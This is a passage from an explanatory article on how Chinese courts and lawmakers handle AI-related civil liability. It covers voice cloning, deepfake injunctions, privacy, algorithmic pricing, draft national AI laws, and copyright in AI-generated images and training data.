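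The court held that owning the copyright in a recording does not include the right to clone the speaker's voice. It found the media company and the software company at fault and ordered them to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000) together. According to the summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the platform did not have to pay damages because it had paid a reasonable price and did not know that the product was unauthorised. The court still ordered the platform and the software company to apologise. Under fault liability, an innocent buyer may have to put things right for the victim but does not have to pay for the loss.

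The SPC later published the case as a typical case and, in a write-up translated by National Law Review, praised the Civil Code's protection of voices as a response to technological development. The Beijing court had asked whether the public could recognise Yin from the synthetic voice's timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. A little over two years later, Article 4 of the Opinion listed the same three features, making the local court's test national guidance.

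### The dead, and people whose details are exposed

The SPC lets close relatives sue over a digital version of a dead person only if someone makes or uses it without authorisation and this infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests. Under Civil Code Article 994, the right to sue belongs to the spouse, children and parents, and passes to other close relatives only if none of these is alive. The rule is easy to apply to a company that uses a dead actor's face to sell medicine, but harder to apply when a daughter commissions a talking portrait of her father and her brother objects, because the SPC's Article 4 does not specify whose authorisation counts when relatives disagree.

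Article 5 covers the use of AI to expose people's private details, which Chinese internet users call "opening the box" (开盒). A user might, for example, pry into someone's private life by having an AI system work out their home address from their phone number and social media accounts. The SPC treats this as a breach of privacy even if all the source information was public and the user never publishes the result. Article 6 can therefore allow a developer to train a model on a public post, while Article 5 prohibits using the same post to target its author's private life.

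Regulators are also extending their rules on digital copies of people. Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the CAC has consulted on draft measures for digital virtual humans. They expect the measures to fill a gap in the existing rules.

### Orders before trial

A fake sexual video using someone's face can keep spreading while her case waits for a hearing, and damages do little to make up for that. People's Court Daily reports that the drafters were concerned about the difficulty of proof, the lack of complaint channels and the cost of suing. In Article 8 they used an existing remedy, the personality rights injunction in Civil Code Article 997. An applicant needs evidence that someone is infringing her rights or is about to, and that she will suffer harm that is hard to repair unless the court acts quickly.

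Article 997 provides for orders against the person committing the infringement, but the SPC's guidance goes further. In the example that Si gave to Liu, the victim of a fake sexual video applies for an injunction, and the court can order the user to stop and online platforms and AI providers to take the necessary measures. This is a substantial gain for victims because even if the person who made the video is anonymous or abroad, the platform can remove it and the AI company can stop its tool from generating more videos of the victim.

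She can seek an injunction without first winning damages from the AI company. Sending the company a notice is cheaper, but the company risks only later damages if it ignores a notice, and a court fine if it disobeys an injunction. In a case listed by China Daily, the Beijing Internet Court had already accepted that a court can issue such an injunction against someone who continues to infringe during a lawsuit.

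Shen Weixing told CCTV News that these injunctions should vary with the situation and go no further than necessary. An order to block one woman's face would probably meet that standard, but an order to close a general-purpose image generator because of one video probably would not. Still, an injunction gives a victim a decision on her own case, while she cannot make the CAC act on a complaint by a particular day.

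### Different prices for different shoppers

PIPL Article 24 forbids companies that use automated decision-making from setting unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms contain an overlapping ban. Under the 2026 Opinion, a shopper can claim for loss if the product or service was the same.

None of these texts defines "unreasonable". Most people would regard a discount for new customers as ordinary marketing, even though it means that loyal ones pay more. In one case in the Beijing authorities' collection *科技法治典型案例集*, a user surnamed Li sued a travel platform over algorithmic discrimination and new-user discounts. Li alleged abuse of market dominance, a competition law claim that requires proof that the company dominates its market, which a shopper who relies on the Opinion does not need to show.

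The shopper must show that others paid less for the same thing, which is difficult when each person sees only one price. If a hotel app charges Wu 600 yuan for a room and his friend 480 yuan, the company may answer that they searched at different times or that the friend had a coupon. Wu would do best to base his claim on the PIPL, because a court will then presume that the company was at fault once he has shown that its use of his data infringed his rights and cost him money.

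The Supreme People's Court expressly supports punitive damages for fake celebrity endorsements that amount to fraud, but it confirms only ordinary liability for price discrimination, so a shopper who lost 120 yuan can expect to recover only about that much. A shopper can get more by proving that the business deceived them. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing ruled for a customer surnamed Hu, a high-tier member of the travel site Ctrip, who had paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room listed at about 1,378 yuan. Ctrip had promised such members lower prices, and the court found false advertising and price fraud. It awarded her the part of the difference that Ctrip had not yet refunded, plus three times the difference, about 4,777 yuan in total. Hu won because Ctrip broke its promise, although the press treated the case as a victory over price discrimination by algorithm.

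Without a promise of that kind, few people will sue over 120 yuan. When a company infringes the rights of many people, PIPL Article 70 also allows prosecutors and certain consumer organisations to sue. They are better placed than Wu to collect prices from thousands of customers and show a pattern.

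## What would a national AI law change?

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, as DigiChina noted in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). It listed the draft again in 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft from the plan, leaving only a general commitment to legislate for the "healthy development" of AI.

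Officials continued to discuss AI legislation throughout 2026. In March the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which passes most of China's laws, promised more research on it, according to Global Times (环球时报, 2026). The justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up that research, as reported in Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also calls for better AI laws, policies and ethical guidelines, according to People's Court Daily.

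Two official plans published on 11 May differ in urgency. The State Council committed to speeding up "comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 34 bills for the year, none of them an AI law. It lists AI separately, among preparatory projects to be reviewed "as circumstances permit". The NPCSC's plan is the better guide to timing, because the State Council can draft laws but not pass them.

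TMTPost reported that in July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "the AI law", using the law's old name. On 3 November another official from the agency promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI statute. The NPCSC did vote on AI that week, but only to ratify an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

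### What two groups of scholars would put in the law

There is no official draft to study, so the best guides to what a law might contain are two drafts by academics, which have no official force. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state think tank, wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and has since revised it. Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues wrote the second, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

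| Question | CASS model law, 2023 | Zhang Linghan draft, 2024 | Position under the 2026 Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove fault? | A developer or provider that breached its duties must show it was not at fault | A provider of "critical" AI must show it was not at fault; others pay if they breached their duties | The claimant, unless a statute provides otherwise |
| When does a provider answer for a user's misuse? | No specific rule | After a notice, or if it knew or should have known | After a notice; the red-flag rule is only in commentary |
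| May developers train on copyrighted works without permission? | No clause | Yes, on conditions | Left open |
| Can AI output have copyright? | No clause | Yes, depending on what the user contributed | Left open |
| Who supervises AI? | A National AI Office, which issues permits for listed types of AI | Existing departments, with powers to inspect and seize | Outside a civil court's powers |

The change in the first row would matter most to victims. Lin, the accountant who lost a contract over a chatbot's invented conviction, now has to prove that the provider was careless. Zhang Linghan's draft counts foundation models (large general-purpose models) as "critical" AI if they exceed a certain level of computing power, size and use. If the chatbot ran on such a model, the provider would have to pay unless it proved that it was not at fault, although Lin would still have to show that she lost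 the contract because of the chatbot's answer. Under the CASS draft, she would probably first need to show that the company had breached one of its duties, such as testing the system before release.

The courts cannot introduce either presumption, because presumed fault requires a law and a judicial interpretation does not count as one. The SPC can at most make companies produce evidence, as it has done with developers in copyright cases. Punitive damages also require a law. Zhang Linghan's group would allow them against companies that knowingly ignore serious safety risks.

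A statute would also strengthen the regulators' rules in court. At present, breaching a CAC measure is only evidence of carelessness. If the legislature wrote the same duty into a law, as both groups propose, a judge could base her decision directly on it.

Courts could not give regulators the proposed powers either. Those require a law or, for some of them, a State Council regulation. The CASS group would require a permit even to develop AI on its "negative list", and regulators would have up to 45 days to review a complete application. It would fine serious offenders up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, while Zhang Linghan's group would allow fines of up to 5 per cent.

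By contrast, the SPC has already adopted most of the Zhang Linghan draft's rule on misuse by users, without a new statute. The draft states its red-flag clause in the text itself, so a district judge would see it. Zhao Jingwu, a Beihang professor who co-wrote the draft, reads the SPC's Article 7 as limiting liability to providers that fail to act after a notice.

### Can an AI-generated picture have copyright?

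On the first of the two questions that the SPC left unanswered, judges could start from a well-known judgment, *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. A man named Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger named Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, with Li's watermark removed. The court held that the picture was a work under copyright law and that Li was its author. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about US$70).

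Under the Copyright Law, a work must be an original intellectual achievement, and its author must be a person or an organisation. The court found Li's intellectual contribution in his choice of prompts, his settings and the changes he made after seeing the first results. It treated the model as a tool, like a camera. The model's designers were not the picture's authors, because they had made only the tool.

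The objection to this reasoning is that a photographer decides where to stand, while a person who types "soft evening light" leaves the placement of each shadow to the software. The same prompt can produce very different pictures. The US Copyright Office relied on this lack of control when it concluded that prompts alone do not currently make someone an author. Li's side can fairly answer that he kept adjusting until he got what he wanted, and that photographers also rely on chance.

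Later Chinese courts reached different results. A court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, protected a picture of a half-heart floating on water, whose maker had repeatedly revised his prompts and then edited the result in Photoshop. In neighbouring Zhangjiagang, a court refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. The designer had used fairly simple prompts and could not produce records of how he had refined the images. The Beijing Internet Court itself later rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had kept no record of making it and could offer only a reconstruction.

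These results conflict less than they seem to. All the courts asked what the person had contributed, and the losing claimants could not prove they had contributed enough. The courts could therefore settle the question by interpreting the word "work" in existing law, and the draft by Zhang Linghan and colleagues would write much the same test into law. The draft would also require users to disclose that a work was mainly AI-generated, and would give users the rights if their contract with the provider was unclear. Courts would find it harder to derive these two rules from interpretation.

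### Can a developer train on copyrighted works?

Copyright in training is harder for courts to settle, because the Copyright Law contains less that they could base a rule on. Developers normally copy whole works to train on them, and copying is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Article 24 of the law lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study and quotation, but does not mention training a commercial model. The list ends with other uses allowed by "laws and administrative regulations", so the State Council could add an exception by regulation, without a new statute. The SPC had an easier starting point for its rule on personal data in training, because the personal information law contains the open-ended phrase "reasonable scope".

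Courts still have some discretion. In a 2011 policy document on intellectual property, the SPC allowed judges to excuse an unlisted use in special circumstances where innovation requires it. They were to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. The judges in the Hangzhou Ultraman case also suggested that training could be fair use if the developer did not aim to reproduce the original expression and did not unreasonably harm the owner. But that case concerned a platform's liability for its users' pictures, so the judges were not ruling on a dispute over training.

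Four illustrators sued over Trik, an image generator linked to the social platform Xiaohongshu, alleging that its developers had trained it on their drawings. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024. No ruling has settled nationally whether such training is lawful, and the drafters of the 2026 Opinion still could not agree on the question.

Zhang Linghan's group would let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not interfere with the work's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source of the data conspicuously.

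Suppose an illustrator earns her living from book covers, and a company trains an image generator on 300 of them. The company would argue that she made the covers to sell books, while it used them to teach a model about shapes and colours. She would reply that publishers now use the model instead of hiring her. The clause would give judges clear authority to excuse training, but they would still have to decide whether competition from the finished model counts as unreasonable harm. The illustrator would have no right to opt out, unlike a person who objects to the use of their public personal data.

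Cities are trying to help developers in the meantime. Hangzhou's draft AI regulation would use flexible supervision to "moderately" widen fair use for training data, according to Hangzhou's Daily Business News (每日商报). Such a provision can influence local officials, but a city cannot add an exception to national copyright law. Local lawmakers and experts interviewed by Outlook magazine (瞭望) wanted national rules on liability and on the intellectual property in training data and output. A new expert draft from Zhejiang University also addresses unlicensed training, Caixin reported in October.

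### Guidance through cases and answers

The SPC's interim plan for both questions uses two tools. The first is the People's Court Case Database, which judges must search before deciding a case. They must take similar cases into account, and if a party relies on a database case, the judgment must respond to it.

The second is the Court Answers Platform, where a more senior or specialist judge replies to each question. The answers are for reference only, and the SPC publishes a selection.

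The case database could work quite well for copyright disputes. If the SPC included both the Changshu and Zhangjiagang judgments, a judge could see what kind of contribution is enough for copyright and what records a claimant needs. But the SPC would also be setting the rule when it chose the cases. If it selected only judgments that excuse training AI on copyrighted works, illustrators would face something close to a national exception that the legislature had never debated.

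### Should courts be making these rules?

Courts can respond to AI faster than lawmakers. The SPC produced its Opinion in under two years, while the State Council has been promising a law since 2023. Individual courts can be quicker still. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) describes a Hangzhou worker who evaluated AI answers for a financial technology company. He refused a demotion and a pay cut, and the company fired him after telling him that AI could replace him. The court held, without needing an AI law, that saving money with AI was not a "material change in objective circumstances", which employment law required for the dismissal. Hangzhou's draft regulation, which has a clause against using AI as a pretext for dismissals, came out later.

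Judges also see what went wrong for a particular person, and the SPC can replace an opinion without a legislative vote. That flexibility is useful while AI is changing quickly, but a company that designs its complaints system around one opinion may have to redesign it when the SPC issues a new one.

Critics can object that the SPC has no mandate to legislate. Under the Legislation Law, it may interpret how statutes apply in trials, but if a new situation calls for a new rule, it should ask the NPCSC to interpret or change the law. The best reply is that a judge cannot put off Lin's case until there is an AI law. The judge has to apply the Civil Code somehow, and it is better for courts to do so consistently. That justifies making fault the default, which is already the Code's rule. It is a weaker defence of treating a chatbot company like the host of a forum, because there the SPC had a real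 choice between two ways of dividing the loss. Pan Jinggui, a law professor quoted by Procuratorate Daily (检察日报), argues that developers shape output through their choice of data, model design and filters, so the old protection for hosts should not automatically apply to them.

The cases are also weaker evidence than they appear. Many disputes settle, courts have put fewer judgments online in recent years, and the SPC decides which ones to promote. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the promoted cases are typical, although selection does help busy judges, who need a few clear examples rather than thousands of routine decisions. The SPC could answer much of this criticism by publishing all AI judgments with names removed, including those that contradict its preferred approach.

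The SPC also wants to help the industry. Shen Weixing told CCTV News that the biggest controversy during drafting was whether rules would hold back technology, and he presented both the fault standard and the open-source exemption as ways to encourage innovation. But some members of the SPC's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain developers' "impulse to profit" and said that companies could not take the profits without the responsibility, according to People's Court Daily. A statute would not remove the problem, because the legislature also wants to help the industry. Its own AI project is about "healthy development", and nearly all the new local regulations are titled as measures to promote the industry.

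Courts have no real answer to the objection that many harms never reach them. A person who loses a job because of a chatbot's false answer may never find out, and a shopper will not sue over 120 yuan. Prosecutors can address some of these harms. In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would generate degrading pictures of soldiers, according to Procuratorate Daily. Such a harm may have no individual claimant. In November 2026 the NPCSC adopted a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors, and both academic drafts would let prosecutors sue over AI that harms large numbers of people. But prosecutors also have to learn of a harm before they can act. A regulator that can inspect a model before anyone complains is better placed to find problems early, and existing rules already give the CAC some of that power.

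### Legislating now or later

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS, told Legal Daily that China should continue with rules for particular fields and write a unified law once it better understands the technology and its uses. He worries that a law covering everything would consist of vague principles, and he sees court cases and local regulations as evidence that can inform a later statute. His view has some merit, because a permit system designed around chatbots in 2023 might have been a poor fit for today's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

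Delaying a national law also has drawbacks. Companies are building their products around the present rules, and they will resist paying to change those products later. Provinces and cities are also drafting rules that impose different duties. According to Outlook, Jiangsu's draft would let people affected by algorithmic decisions in fields such as health and finance demand an understandable explanation, while Hangzhou's would require companies to assess how explainable their algorithms are and describe their basic principles and limits to users. A company serving the whole country would have to follow both.

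The questions that courts cannot settle are fairly specific, especially presumed fault for powerful systems and a secure legal basis for training, so the legislature could deal with them by amending existing statutes instead of passing one large AI law. It is already doing this for cars. Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026) reports that the draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law has a new chapter on autonomous vehicles, covering when they may use public roads, how to handle violations and how to insure them. A similar amendment to the Copyright Law could settle whether the illustrator has a claim, without first requiring agreement on how to regulate every other use of AI.
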